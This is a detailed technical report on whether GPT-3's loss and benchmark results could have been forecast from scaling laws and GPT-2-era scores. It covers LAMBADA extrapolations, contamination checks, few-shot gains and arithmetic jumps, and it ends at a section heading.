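Brown and colleagues plotted the loss of GPT-3, its smaller versions and six other models with as few as 100,000 parameters, and drew the line 2.57 × C^(−0.048) through the results. At GPT-3's compute, the line gives a loss of 1.73. The January law, written in the same form, is almost identical: 2.66 × C^(−0.050).

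The table puts this next to the other forecasts, all converted to nats per token.

| Formula | Public in | What goes in | Loss at GPT-3's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word curve, Hestness and colleagues | 2019 | 300 billion tokens | 1.66 |
| Character curve, Hestness and colleagues | 2019 | 300 billion tokens | about 2.2 |
| WikiText-103 formula, Rosenfeld and colleagues | 2019 | unlimited size and data | 2.3 |
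| Parameter law, Kaplan and colleagues | January 2020 | 175 billion parameters | 1.60 |
| Data law, Kaplan and colleagues | January 2020 | 300 billion tokens | 1.64 |
| Compute law, Kaplan and colleagues | January 2020 | 3,640 petaflop/s-days | 1.76 |
| Line through GPT-3's results, Brown and colleagues | May 2020 | 3,640 petaflop/s-days | 1.73 |

Even with the January paper, a careless reader could have used the wrong law. The parameter law assumes that the model is trained until it stops improving, which GPT-3 was not, so its forecast of the error is 7% too low. The data law assumes that the model is large enough for only data to matter, and its forecast is also too low. Only the compute law describes a model whose training stops early.

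The curves are so shallow that an error of a few percent in the loss corresponds to a large difference in resources. Under the compute law, lowering the loss from 1.76 to 1.73 takes about 40% more compute, and reaching the parameter law's 1.60 would take more than six times what GPT-3 used. The formula from Rosenfeld and colleagues gives 2.3, which is the parameter law's value for a model of GPT-2's size. Their formula thus implies that making the model a hundred times larger would not lower the loss.

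The agreement between 1.76 and 1.73 is also less exact than it looks, because the two losses were measured on different texts. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on the enlarged GPT-2 web text, while Brown and colleagues used a held-out part of GPT-3's own training mixture. GPT-3's longer context also lowers its loss, because later tokens in a passage are easier to predict. These differences could easily shift the loss by more than 0.03 nats. Chance could too, since Kaplan and colleagues found that repeating a run with a different random starting point changed the loss by about 0.02.

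The compute law can be checked on a single text, the Penn Treebank, where GPT-2 had a perplexity of 35.8 and GPT-3 had 20.5. That is a fall in loss from 3.58 to 3.02 nats per word, or about 0.4 nats per token. According to Kaplan and colleagues, testing a model on unfamiliar text adds a roughly constant amount to its loss, so nearly all of an improvement on web text should also appear on the Penn Treebank. If GPT-2's training used between 20 and 50 petaflop/s-days, the law predicts a fall of 0.4 to 0.5 nats per token. The estimate of GPT-2's compute is rough, but the result is reasonable support for the law, and the test does not depend on OpenAI's choice of training mixture.

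### A breakdown predicted near GPT-3's scale

Kaplan and colleagues noticed in the January paper that their laws contradict each other if extended far enough, which was a reason to doubt the paper's forecast. An efficient training run puts most of any extra compute into a larger model, so the amount of text grows slowly, roughly as C^0.26. The data law then allows the loss to fall only about as fast as C^(−0.03), but the compute law has it falling as C^(−0.05). The two lines must eventually cross, and beyond that point the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows.

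"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" put the crossing at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, and warned that these numbers could be off by a factor of ten either way. It also conjectured that the crossing might mark the point at which a model has extracted all the reliable information in text.

In January 2020 the paper described this point as "still many orders of magnitude away". GPT-3 came out four months later, trained with more than a third of the compute estimated for that point, which was within the estimate's margin of error. A cautious reader who knew how much compute GPT-3 would use would have had to allow for the possibility that the curve would bend just before reaching that amount.

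Brown and colleagues thought one could "perhaps" detect a slight bend in the trend on their chart. They also checked for overfitting, which the contradiction between the laws suggested. An overfitted model does well on its training text but worse on new text, and they found that this gap grew only minimally with model size. GPT-3 therefore confirmed the compute law at the edge of the range in which the researchers who proposed it trusted it. Those researchers had no theory of why the law worked, and wrote that without one it was hard to know when to rely on it.

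### The balance between size and data

The law predicted GPT-3's loss well, but part of the accompanying advice turned out to be wrong. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model about five times larger and use only twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says this conclusion led to very large models such as GPT-3. Brown and colleagues write that, because of it, they trained much larger models on far fewer tokens than usual.

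In 2022 DeepMind revised the balance in a paper about a model called Chinchilla. It found that size and data should grow in equal proportion, with roughly 20 tokens for every parameter. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat an earlier DeepMind model four times its size that had used about the same compute. The three recipes would spend GPT-3's budget very differently:

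| | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The January 2020 rule, taken literally | about 500 billion | about 100 billion |
| GPT-3 as built | 175 billion | 300 billion |
| The Chinchilla rule | about 50 billion | about 1 trillion |

DeepMind attributed much of the disagreement to the training schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had mostly trained their models for a fixed number of steps, gradually lowering the learning rate to zero. Partway through such a schedule, a model has a higher error than one whose schedule ends at that point. This made short runs on little data look less effective than they were, so larger models seemed the better use of compute.

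A forecast of loss could be accurate even if the recipe for balancing model size against training data was wrong, because loss is not very sensitive to that balance. By the January paper's estimate, a model can be 0.6 to 2.2 times the ideal size and need only 20% more compute, which corresponds to a difference of about 1% in loss. The runs that established the compute law therefore gave little evidence about the best balance.

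This makes the public papers from before 2020 look better. Hestness and colleagues found in 2017 that the best model grew more slowly than its dataset. OpenAI concluded the opposite, although it was asking how to spend a fixed budget, while Hestness and colleagues were asking which model best fits a given dataset. Rosenfeld and colleagues had published a formula whose core has the same three terms as the one DeepMind fitted in 2022, and had shown how to use it to find the cheapest combination of model size and data. The form of their formula was sound, but their experiments were too small to estimate its constants.

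### What a reader could have known in December 2019

A careful reader of the public papers could have known that loss falls smoothly with scale, that it falls slowly in language, and that nobody had yet seen it level off on a real task. The papers also showed that small runs can predict larger ones within the range that researchers had tried. That was enough to expect GPT-3 to have a lower loss than GPT-2.

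The evidence available in 2019 was not enough to predict how much lower GPT-3's error would be. The available formulas gave 1.66, 2.2 and 2.3 nats per token, and a forecaster had no good way to choose between them. The most accurate formula, which gave 1.66, was based on outdated networks, while the one with the best record of extrapolation implied no improvement. Averaging the three would have given a forecast of about 2.05, which is 18% too high and captures less than half of the improvement over a model of GPT-2's size.

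Kaplan and colleagues narrowed the range mainly by training models similar to GPT-2, with the same kind of network, nearly the same kind of text, and sizes up to GPT-2's. Predicting GPT-3's loss from their results meant extending the trend line by about two orders of magnitude in compute. Their formulas also predicted loss directly from a compute budget, which none of the earlier ones did.

Kaplan and McCandlish, who had the best forecast of GPT-3's loss, were also helping to design GPT-3, so their forecast was not independent. The GPT-3 paper's list of contributions credits them with applying the scaling laws to "help predict and guide" decisions about model and data size.

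## What do GPT-2's benchmark scores predict when extended to GPT-3's size?

A forecaster who extended GPT-2's scores on LAMBADA, a test of guessing a passage's last word, could have predicted anything from 72% to 96% for GPT-3. GPT-3 scored 76% with no examples in the prompt and 86% with several. Forecasts for other benchmarks vary even more, partly because OpenAI changed the training data and prompts between the two models. The forecasts below are new calculations for this report and, unless marked otherwise, use only scores that were public by the end of 2019.

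### Extending the LAMBADA scores

Radford and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2 on LAMBADA:

| Parameters | 117 million | 345 million | 762 million | 1,542 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 45.99% | 55.48% | 60.12% | 63.24% |

If gains really are log-linear, as the paper described them, every tenfold increase in size adds the same number of points. The straight line that best fits the four scores rises by 15.5 points per tenfold increase and passes through 64.2% at GPT-2's size. GPT-3 is 113 times larger than GPT-2, which is 2.055 tenfold increases. The line therefore gives:

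64.2 + 15.5 × 2.055 ≈ 96%

A straight line can't keep predicting scores as models grow, because no score can exceed 100%. This line reaches 100% at about 320 billion parameters. The same paper also reports scores on the Children's Book Test, in which a model picks a missing word from ten options. The line for common nouns on that test reaches 105% at GPT-3's size.

A logistic curve avoids this problem. It is S-shaped and approaches 100% without reaching it, because each increase in size multiplies the odds of a right answer instead of adding points. The odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. They rise from 0.85 for the smallest model to 1.72 for GPT-2, and the best-fitting curve multiplies them by 1.88 for every tenfold increase. The curve puts GPT-2's odds at 1.79, so for GPT-3:

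odds ≈ 1.79 × 1.88^2.055 ≈ 6.5

Odds of 6.5 to 1 correspond to a score of 87%.

Both curves understate the slowdown already visible in the four scores. Between successive models, the gain per tenfold increase in parameters falls from 20 points to 13 and then to 10. If it stayed at 10 points beyond GPT-2, a model of GPT-3's size would score 84%. A result from the second half of 2019 suggested a sharper slowdown. Nvidia's Megatron-LM, with 8.3 billion parameters, scored 66.5%, only 3.3 points more than GPT-2, or 4.5 points per tenfold increase. Continuing from Megatron-LM at that rate gives 72% at GPT-3's size.

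| Method | Forecast for GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Line from GPT-2 to Megatron-LM | 72% |
| Line through the two largest GPT-2 models | 84% |
| Logistic curve through all four GPT-2 models | 87% |
| Straight line through all four GPT-2 models | 96% |
| **GPT-3, zero-shot** | **76.2%** |
| **GPT-3, few-shot** | **86.4%** |

Four scores are very few for a forecast over this distance. The models behind them span a 13-fold range of sizes, and GPT-3 is 113 times the size of the largest. A parabola fits the four scores more closely than the line or the logistic curve, but it peaks at 65% near 5 billion parameters and falls to 49% at GPT-3's size. Few people would believe that forecast, but the scores give no reason to reject it. People would reject it because they expect larger models to do better.

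The usual formula gives the logistic curve a 95% prediction interval of 75% to 93%, which includes both of GPT-3's scores. This range is probably too narrow to reflect a forecaster's uncertainty, because the formula leaves out the chance that a logistic curve is the wrong shape.

### A filter and a blank

Brown and colleagues published LAMBADA scores for all eight models in the GPT-3 series, so we can compare GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of nearly the same size.

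| Parameters (GPT-2 / GPT-3 series) | GPT-2 series | GPT-3 series, zero-shot | GPT-3 series, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 / 125 million | 46.0% | 42.7% | 22.0% |
| 345 / 350 million | 55.5% | 54.3% | 40.4% |
| 762 / 760 million | 60.1% | about 60% | 63.2% |
| 1.5 / 1.3 billion | 63.2% | 63.6% | 57.0% |
| 2.7 billion | | 67.1% | 78.1% |
| 6.7 billion | | 70.3% | 79.1% |
| 13 billion | | 72.5% | 81.3% |
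| 175 billion | | 76.2% | 86.4% |

The zero-shot scores nearly match GPT-2's up to 1.5 billion parameters and then flatten. The gain per tenfold increase in parameters is 20 points up to 1.3 billion, 9 points from 1.3 billion to 13 billion, and 3 points from 13 billion to 175 billion. Even a logistic curve through the models with 1.3 and 13 billion parameters would have predicted 81% for GPT-3, which is too high.

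The near match between the two series is partly a coincidence, because the papers did not run the test in the same way. The answer in LAMBADA is always the last word of a sentence, but the passage given to a language model doesn't indicate this. Radford and colleagues found that most of GPT-2's errors were words that could continue the sentence but not end it. They added a stop-word filter, which bars such words as answers, and GPT-2's score rose from 52.7% to 63.2%. At the rate of improvement between the two largest GPT-2 models, a tenfold increase in size would have raised the score by about as much.

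Brown and colleagues mention the filter as an earlier, partial solution and do not report using one. If their zero-shot score is unfiltered, the fair starting point is GPT-2's unfiltered score of 52.7%. Converting that score to odds and multiplying by the same factor as before gives about 80% for GPT-3, four points too high.

The filter also casts doubt on the forecast of 72%, which came closest to GPT-3's zero-shot score but probably by accident. Nvidia described its LAMBADA test in some detail without mentioning a filter. Its model with 355 million parameters scored 45.2%, ten points below OpenAI's model of almost the same size. The filter added about that much to GPT-2's score, so the slowdown between GPT-2 and Megatron-LM may come mostly from comparing a filtered score with an unfiltered one. A line from GPT-2's unfiltered score to Megatron-LM climbs by 19 points per tenfold increase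 in parameters and gives 92% for GPT-3.

For the few-shot test, Brown and colleagues replaced the last word of each passage with a blank, wrote the answer after an arrow, and put several solved cases in the prompt. This format indicated that the answer had to be exactly one word. GPT-3's score rose by ten points, to 86.4%. Most of the gain seems to come from the blanks, since GPT-3 scored 77.8% without them. A single solved case lowered the score to 72.5%.

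A forecaster who had tried this format on GPT-2 in 2019 might well have given up on it. In the GPT-3 series, the format lowers the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score by almost seven points and the smallest model's by about twenty. It reliably helps only models with at least 2.7 billion parameters. The logistic curve's prediction of 87% almost exactly matches GPT-3's few-shot score, but this too is luck, because the curve extends scores from a different format.

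### Diminishing returns

The apparent slowdown on LAMBADA led to a public disagreement shortly before GPT-3 came out. On 21 April 2020, after the cut-off for the main test, twelve researchers including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio argued in *Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman et al., 2020) that language models were approaching the limits of what text alone can teach. The paper divided the possible sources of a model's knowledge into five "World Scopes": small collections of text, the internet, perception, physical action and social life. Most research was at the internet stage, and the paper argued that understanding language would require moving on to the later ones.

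LAMBADA was one of the main pieces of evidence for diminishing returns from scale. GPT-2, Megatron-LM and Microsoft's Turing-NLG had 1.5, 8.3 and 17 billion parameters, but they scored within a few points of each other, all below about 68%. The last doubling in size, from Megatron-LM to Turing-NLG, had added only 1.5 points. The April 2020 version of "Experience Grounds Language", as quoted by Brown and colleagues, concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward".

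Brown and colleagues replied in the GPT-3 paper that scaling was still promising, citing a zero-shot gain of eight points over Turing-NLG. Bisk and colleagues revised their paper on 2 November 2020 to account for GPT-3. They called the gain impressive but noted that a quarter of the test remained unsolved. They now expected further gains from more scale, although "the slope of the increase is quickly decreasing".

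Each side can find support in the scores. Across laboratories, the slope rose from just under 5 points per tenfold increase in size between Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG to 8 points between Turing-NLG and GPT-3. But GPT-3 differed from Turing-NLG in more than size, and OpenAI's own model with 13 billion parameters scored 72.5%, beating Turing-NLG with fewer parameters. By that comparison, more than half of the eight-point gain came from something other than scale. Within the GPT-3 series, where the training recipe is much the same at every size, zero-shot gains shrank quickly.

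The argument about diminishing returns had a different weakness. It treated the unsolved third of LAMBADA as a measure of what text can't teach, although Radford and colleagues had reported in February 2019 that most of GPT-2's errors were words that could have continued the sentence but not ended it. With the few-shot format, GPT-3 left less than 14% of the test unsolved, even though the format gave it no new information about the physical world. The revised paper counts only the zero-shot gain.

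A forecaster who trusted the April paper would still have come close to GPT-3's zero-shot score. A line from GPT-2 through Turing-NLG, extended to GPT-3's size, gives 73%. But it would have been a mistake to conclude from a small expected gain on one test that a much larger model was not worth building.

### Extending perplexity

Radford and colleagues also reported perplexity on LAMBADA and the Penn Treebank. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss, so the natural way to extrapolate is to fit a power law to the losses of the four GPT-2 models.

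On LAMBADA, perplexity falls from 35.13 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 8.63 for the largest. The loss is proportional to N^(−0.195), where N is the number of parameters, and the fitted loss at GPT-2's size is 2.11 nats. For GPT-3:

loss ≈ 2.11 × 113^(−0.195) ≈ 0.84 nats

perplexity ≈ e^0.84 ≈ 2.3

GPT-3's zero-shot perplexity on LAMBADA was 3.00. On the Penn Treebank, where perplexity falls from 65.85 to 35.76 across the four GPT-2 models, the exponent is −0.061. The same steps give a predicted perplexity of 14 for GPT-3, which reached 20.5. Measured in loss, GPT-3 achieved about 80% of the predicted improvement on LAMBADA and 60% on the Penn Treebank.

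Adding a floor to the power law, as Rosenfeld and colleagues did in 2019, makes the curve fit the four points better but leads to the opposite error:

| Perplexity | GPT-2 | Power law | Power law with a floor | GPT-3, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 3.00 |
| Penn Treebank | 35.76 | 14 | 26 | 20.5 |

The fitted floor for the Penn Treebank is a perplexity of about 25, and GPT-3 scored well below that. With four models, a forecaster can't tell a curve that is about to level off from one that is only bending slightly. The two versions still give a range, and GPT-3's score falls within it on both tests.

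Like the parameter law of January 2020, the plain power law includes no limit on performance other than model size, so it predicts too low a loss. GPT-3's few-shot perplexity on LAMBADA was 1.92, lower than even the plain power law predicts, but this is again because the few-shot prompts used a fill-in-the-blank format.

### Four more benchmarks

Radford and colleagues also tested GPT-2 on pronoun resolution, reading comprehension, trivia and translation. They charted how scores rose with model size but gave exact numbers mainly for the largest model, so a forecaster would have had to read most of the smaller models' scores off the charts or use the trend from another test.

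The last column of the table multiplies GPT-2's odds on each test by 3.65, the factor by which the odds on LAMBADA rise along the logistic curve between GPT-2's size and GPT-3's.

| Benchmark | GPT-2 | GPT-3 zero-shot | GPT-3 one-shot | GPT-3 few-shot | Forecast with LAMBADA's trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd (pronouns) | 70.7% | 88.3% | 89.7% | 88.6% | 90% |
| CoQA (reading), F1 | 55 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 82 |
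| Natural Questions (trivia) | 4.1% | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% | 14% |
| French to English, BLEU | 11.5 | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 32 |

F1 measures how many words a model's answer shares with the reference answer, and BLEU measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human one. Neither is a percentage of right answers, so converting them to odds is questionable.

The trend borrowed from LAMBADA is surprisingly accurate. It comes within two points of GPT-3's zero-shot scores on the first three tests and falls between its zero-shot and one-shot scores in translation. But a forecaster in 2019 had no good reason to expect these four tasks to improve at the same rate as LAMBADA. The changes between GPT-2 and GPT-3 also make some of the matches misleading.

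Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, shows this most clearly. According to the paper, GPT-2 got 5.3 times as many answers right as the smallest model, so the smallest model must have scored about 0.8%. Extending the two models' scores to GPT-3's size gives 10% with a straight line, 49% with a logistic curve, and 87% with a power law, in which every tenfold increase in size multiplies the score by the same factor. The odds of a correct answer rose more than twice as steeply on this test as on LAMBADA, so the trend borrowed from LAMBADA does not fit this test's own scores.

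It is also unclear which GPT-3 score to use for comparison, but the few-shot score of 29.9% is the closest match because Radford and colleagues put example questions and answers in GPT-2's prompt. They had also removed all Wikipedia pages from GPT-2's training text, while GPT-3 was trained on English Wikipedia about three times over, and the questions ask for details found there. The GPT-3 model with 1.3 billion parameters was slightly smaller than GPT-2, yet it got 9.7% in the few-shot test, more than double GPT-2's score. A straight line through the scores of that model and the smallest in the GPT-3 series gives 26% for the full GPT-3. Most of the gap between the forecast of 10% and the few-shot score of 29.9% therefore came from changes in data and prompting, which no trend in size could include.

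The data changed even more for translation. Radford and colleagues had filtered out pages in other languages and found only 10 MB of French left in the training text, so they were surprised that GPT-2 could translate at all. Brown and colleagues dropped the language filter, and about 7% of GPT-3's text was not in English. That is tens of gigabytes, though only part of it was French. A forecaster who assumed that GPT-3 would learn French from the same 10 MB would have had good reason to predict a score much lower than 39.2.

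The Winograd test asks which noun a pronoun refers to when grammar alone can't decide. In an example from Bisk and colleagues, a driver chooses a compact parking space because "it" looked big enough, where "it" means the space. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the car. They considered such sentences hard for a model that learns only from text. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%. The test has only 273 questions, so GPT-2's score has a margin of error of about five points either way. GPT-3's score of 88% is well outside that margin. But the 1.3-billion-parameter model in the GPT-3 series scored 76.9%, six points more than GPT-2, so again size does not explain the whole gain.

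CoQA asks a series of questions about a document, some of which depend on earlier ones. GPT-2 scored 55, matching or beating three of four older systems trained on more than 127,000 examples. Radford and colleagues were cautious about this score because GPT-2 often relied on simple tricks, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the document. A reader could have concluded that such tricks would soon stop raising the score. GPT-3 scored 85, four points below the human score of 89 given in the GPT-2 paper.

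### Test questions in the training data

If a model has seen a test during training, a high score may show memory rather than skill. Radford and colleagues looked for eight-word sequences that appeared in both the tests and GPT-2's training text. Removing every LAMBADA passage with any overlap lowered GPT-2's score from 63.2% to 62.9%. On CoQA, the overlap raised GPT-2's score by between half a point and one point.

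GPT-3's training text was more likely than GPT-2's to contain test questions, because it was far larger and included a broad sample of the web. Brown and colleagues tried to delete the test questions before training, but a bug left some of them in, and they could not afford to train the model again. Instead, they labeled a test example "dirty" if it shared a sequence of words (usually 8 to 13) with the training text, and scored the remaining "clean" examples separately.

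| Benchmark, few-shot | Share of clean examples | Score on all | Score on clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 57% | 86.4% | 86.0% |
| Winograd | 40% | 88.6% | 86.2% |
| CoQA, F1 | 36% | 86.0 | 87.1 |
| Natural Questions | 99% | 29.9% | 29.8% |
| French to English, BLEU | 86% | 41.4 | 41.4 |

The scores for CoQA and translation differ slightly from those above because they come from separate runs, and the translation score also uses another version of BLEU.

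Of the five, only Winograd shows a noticeable drop. Brown and colleagues found 132 of its 273 questions in the training text, although in a different format. The drop of 2.4 points on 109 clean questions could easily be chance. They acknowledge that the clean examples might happen to be easier, which would hide the effect of memorization. They thought this unlikely because so many tests showed almost no change, and because small models, which can memorize less, showed similar shifts.

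Contamination therefore explains little of GPT-3's improvement on these tests, and its effect on the scores is much smaller than the differences between the forecasts. It mattered more because it ruled out six of the eight datasets in the GPT-2 paper's main table, so no one could check forecasts for those six.

### Records that belonged to other models

Most people who followed progress in 2019 watched leaderboards such as SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, where fine-tuned models held the top places. The best SuperGLUE average was 89.0 by the time GPT-3 appeared. GPT-3 scored 71.8, whereas someone who extended the trend in top scores and expected the largest language model to set the next record would have forecast 90 or more.

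The size of the gap between a prompted GPT-3 and the best fine-tuned model varied greatly from test to test:

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-3 few-shot | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | trivia, without looking anything up | 71.2 | 60.5 |
| StoryCloze | choosing the end of a story | 87.7 | 91.8 |
| HellaSwag | choosing the next step in a story or set of instructions | 79.3 | 85.6 |
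| Winogrande | harder pronoun questions | 77.7 | 84.6 |
| SuperGLUE | eight mixed tasks | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| RACE | high-school English exams | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| DROP | reading questions that need counting or arithmetic | 36.5 | 89.1 |

No single correction would have made a forecast from leaderboard scores accurate for GPT-3. Subtracting five points works for story tasks but fails badly for exam questions. Brown and colleagues suggest that GPT-3's weak results are partly due to its processing text only from left to right. Many of the best fine-tuned models can use the words on both sides of a gap, which may help when a task requires rereading a passage or comparing two sentences.

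Leaderboard scores also didn't reflect how many examples each model needed. BERT-Large, Google's 2018 model, averaged 69.0 on SuperGLUE after fine-tuning on about 125,000 examples. GPT-3 scored less than three points higher with 32 examples per task in the prompt, and fewer than eight per task would have been enough to beat BERT-Large.

The GPT-2 paper has no SuperGLUE scores to extend, but someone could have produced them in 2019 by prompting models of that size. Among the GPT-3 models, the average few-shot score on the development set, whose questions are separate from the test set, rose from 50.2 for the smallest model to 60.0 at 1.3 billion parameters and 73.2 at 175 billion. A forecaster who had started such a series with GPT-2 would have tracked the right quantity, starting about thirty points below the record.

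## Could few-shot learning and arithmetic have been predicted?

A reader of the GPT-2 paper could have predicted that a much larger model would make better use of worked examples in its prompt. GPT-3's arithmetic was far harder to predict. Models of GPT-2's size get about 5% of two-digit sums right and hardly any three-digit sums. Curves fitted to their scores predict that GPT-3 would get at most 18% of two-digit sums and 5% of three-digit sums right, but it got 100% and 80%. Some researchers argue that such jumps appear because answers are scored as either right or wrong, and that a finer score would show steady progress. That may be partly true, but a finer score would not have made a forecast based on models as small as GPT-2 accurate.

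### How a prompt teaches a task

For one of their tests, Brown and colleagues put a random symbol or space between the letters of a word and asked the model to recover the word. A short few-shot prompt for this task could look like this:

```
Remove the extra symbols and write the word.
t.a!b/l.e = table
g/a r.d!e.n = garden
w.i/n!t e.r =
```

The first line is an instruction, the next two are solved examples, and the last is the question. The model treats all of it as the beginning of a document and predicts what comes next. A document that starts this way most likely continues with "winter", so a model that is good enough at predicting text will write that. The examples do not change the model's parameters, so they have no effect on a later prompt that leaves them out.

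GPT-3 recovered 67% of the words with 100 solved examples in the prompt, 45% with one example, and 8% with only an instruction. Brown and colleagues concluded that the model seems to learn this task from the prompt, because such text is unlikely to be in the training data, though they could not rule this out. They left open whether in-context learning in general involves learning something new from the examples or recognizing a task from training.

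### What GPT-2 had already shown

The GPT-2 paper explained why prompting might work. Web pages contain tasks together with their solutions. For example, one page in GPT-2's training text quotes a man who hates the word "perfume" and finds it somewhat better in French: "parfum". A model that gets better at predicting such passages has to get better at translating. Radford and colleagues therefore speculated that a language model with enough capacity would learn to infer and perform tasks without anyone training it to.

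Their tests of this idea gave poor results. GPT-2's summaries, prompted by adding "TL;DR:" after the article, scored 21.4 on a measure of overlap with human summaries, compared with 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article. GPT-2 translated English into French slightly worse than a program that replaced each word with its counterpart from an automatically built dictionary.

Nobody had published how the benefit of examples changes with model size. Radford and colleagues did not compare prompts with different numbers of examples, and they reported the hint's effect on summaries only for the largest model.

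The GPT-3 paper fills this gap with an argument in its introduction. In-context learning requires a model to store many skills in its parameters, and loss falls smoothly as models grow, so it is plausible that in-context learning improves strongly too. Someone could have made much the same argument in 2019 from the GPT-2 paper and the learning curves of Hestness and colleagues, and correctly expected larger models to be better at in-context learning, but could not have used it to estimate how much better.

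### Do examples help larger models more?

Brown and colleagues averaged scores across 42 benchmarks and found that few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores. They suggested that larger models are perhaps better at learning from the prompt. The average hides large differences between tests. The table shows how many points the examples added (the few-shot score minus the zero-shot score).

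| Benchmark | 125 million parameters | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions (trivia) | 3.7 | 15.0 | 25.3 | 27.1 |
| Natural Questions (trivia) | 1.1 | 5.3 | 13.2 | 15.3 |
| SuperGLUE (eight mixed tasks) | 9.6 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 2.8 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 6.9 |
| SAT analogies | −5.1 | −3.5 | 0.8 | 11.5 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the next step) | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

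On the first three tests, the gap widens steadily across these four sizes. On TriviaQA, it narrows at the largest size because GPT-3's zero-shot score jumps by more than 20 points. On HellaSwag, the examples make no difference at any size.

Even where the gap between few-shot and zero-shot scores widens, larger models may not be making better use of the examples. On WebQuestions, examples multiplied the number of right answers by 3.1 for the smallest model, 2.9 for the largest, and between 3.1 and 4.2 for the sizes in between. If the multiplier stays constant, the gap in points grows as the zero-shot score rises. Some of the benefit also comes from showing the model what form the answer should take. On WiC, a yes-or-no task in SuperGLUE, models with up to 13 billion parameters scored 0% without examples. Guessing would have scored 50%, so they were evidently not answering yes or no.

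A forecaster could have measured the multiplier on GPT-2 and applied it to a larger model. Using the multiplier at 1.3 billion parameters, a forecaster who also knew GPT-3's zero-shot scores would have predicted 32% on Natural Questions, where GPT-3 scored 29.9%, and 61% on WebQuestions, where it scored 41.5%.

The analogy questions would have misled anyone who tried this. They come from an old American college entrance exam, and each one gives a pair of words, such as "audacious" and "boldness", and asks which of five other pairs is related in the same way. For models near GPT-2's size, adding examples to the prompt slightly lowered the score, as it did on LAMBADA. Only the full GPT-3 gained much from examples, reaching 65%, compared with 57% for the average college applicant. An experimenter with GPT-2 would have concluded that examples don't help with analogies, which was true for models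 of that size.

### Sums and scrambled words

Brown and colleagues wrote ten arithmetic tests of 2,000 random problems each. The prompt contained 50 solved problems, and an answer counted only if it was entirely correct. GPT-3 solved 100% of the two-digit additions and 98.9% of the two-digit subtractions. It scored 80.2% on three-digit addition and 94.2% on three-digit subtraction. On both operations, it scored about 25% with four digits and 9 to 10% with five digits. It got 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right and 21.3% of problems like 6 + (4 × 8).

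The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions and scored under 10% on every other arithmetic task. Oddly, it got 73% of two-digit additions right with one example in the prompt but only 55.5% with fifty.

GPT-3 had not simply memorized the answers. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the subtractions. Many of the wrong answers came from mistakes such as not carrying a 1.

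They also made five tests from 10,000 common words. The model had to remove inserted symbols, undo a rotation of the letters ("lyinevitab" for "inevitably"), solve two kinds of anagram, and read words spelled backwards.

Nobody had published GPT-2's scores on any of these tests, but the four smallest GPT-3 models are almost the same sizes as the four GPT-2 models, so their scores are a reasonable guide to what an experimenter could have measured in 2019. The last two columns below extrapolate these scores to 175 billion parameters, first with a straight line and then with a logistic curve. The logistic curve nearly matched GPT-3's few-shot score on LAMBADA.

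| Test, few-shot | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion | Line predicts | Logistic curve predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 2.0% | 4.5% | 55.5% | 100% | 9% | 18% |
| Three-digit addition | 0.2% | 0.6% | 8.4% | 80% | 1% | 5% |
| Removing symbols | 0.1% | 4.2% | 27.3% | 67.2% | 12% | 99% |
| Rotated letters | 4.6% | 14.5% | 27.7% | 37.9% | 33% | 67% |
| Easier anagrams | 1.9% | 9.9% | 25.6% | 39.7% | 26% | 81% |

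Both forecasts are far too low for arithmetic. For the word tests, the line is too low and the logistic curve is too high, so always choosing the steeper curve would not have been a reliable fix for the arithmetic forecasts. Every model failed on words spelled backwards. GPT-3 got 0.4% of them right, hardly more than models a tenth of its size or smaller.

The smaller models' scores for three-digit addition also rest on very few correct answers. The smallest model solved 3 problems out of 2,000, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model solved 11. A forecaster would have had to recognize the start of a steep rise from a difference of eight correct answers.

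### Two tests that compare sentences

GPT-3 did worse on tests that involve comparing two pieces of text. In ANLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither, so guessing gives 33%. The test has three rounds of questions, chosen because they had fooled earlier models. Every version of GPT-3 below 175 billion parameters scored almost exactly at chance. The full model scored 36.8% and 34.0% on the first two rounds and 40.2% on the third, where the best fine-tuned model scored 48.3%. Brown and colleagues put the random error on the third round at about 1.2 points, so the small gain over chance there is probably real.

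WiC tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than chance, and rewording the prompt did not help. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 did poorly because it reads text only from left to right, and they suggested training a bidirectional model of similar size.

That turned out to be unnecessary. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) point out in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that Google's PaLM also reads from left to right, yet scored above chance on WiC at 540 billion parameters, with about eight times GPT-3's compute. The score jumped between the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, which had used about as much compute as GPT-3, and the 540-billion-parameter one. In 2020 the people who knew GPT-3 best had results from eight models, and those results gave no sign that scale alone would be enough.

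### The argument that nobody can forecast such jumps

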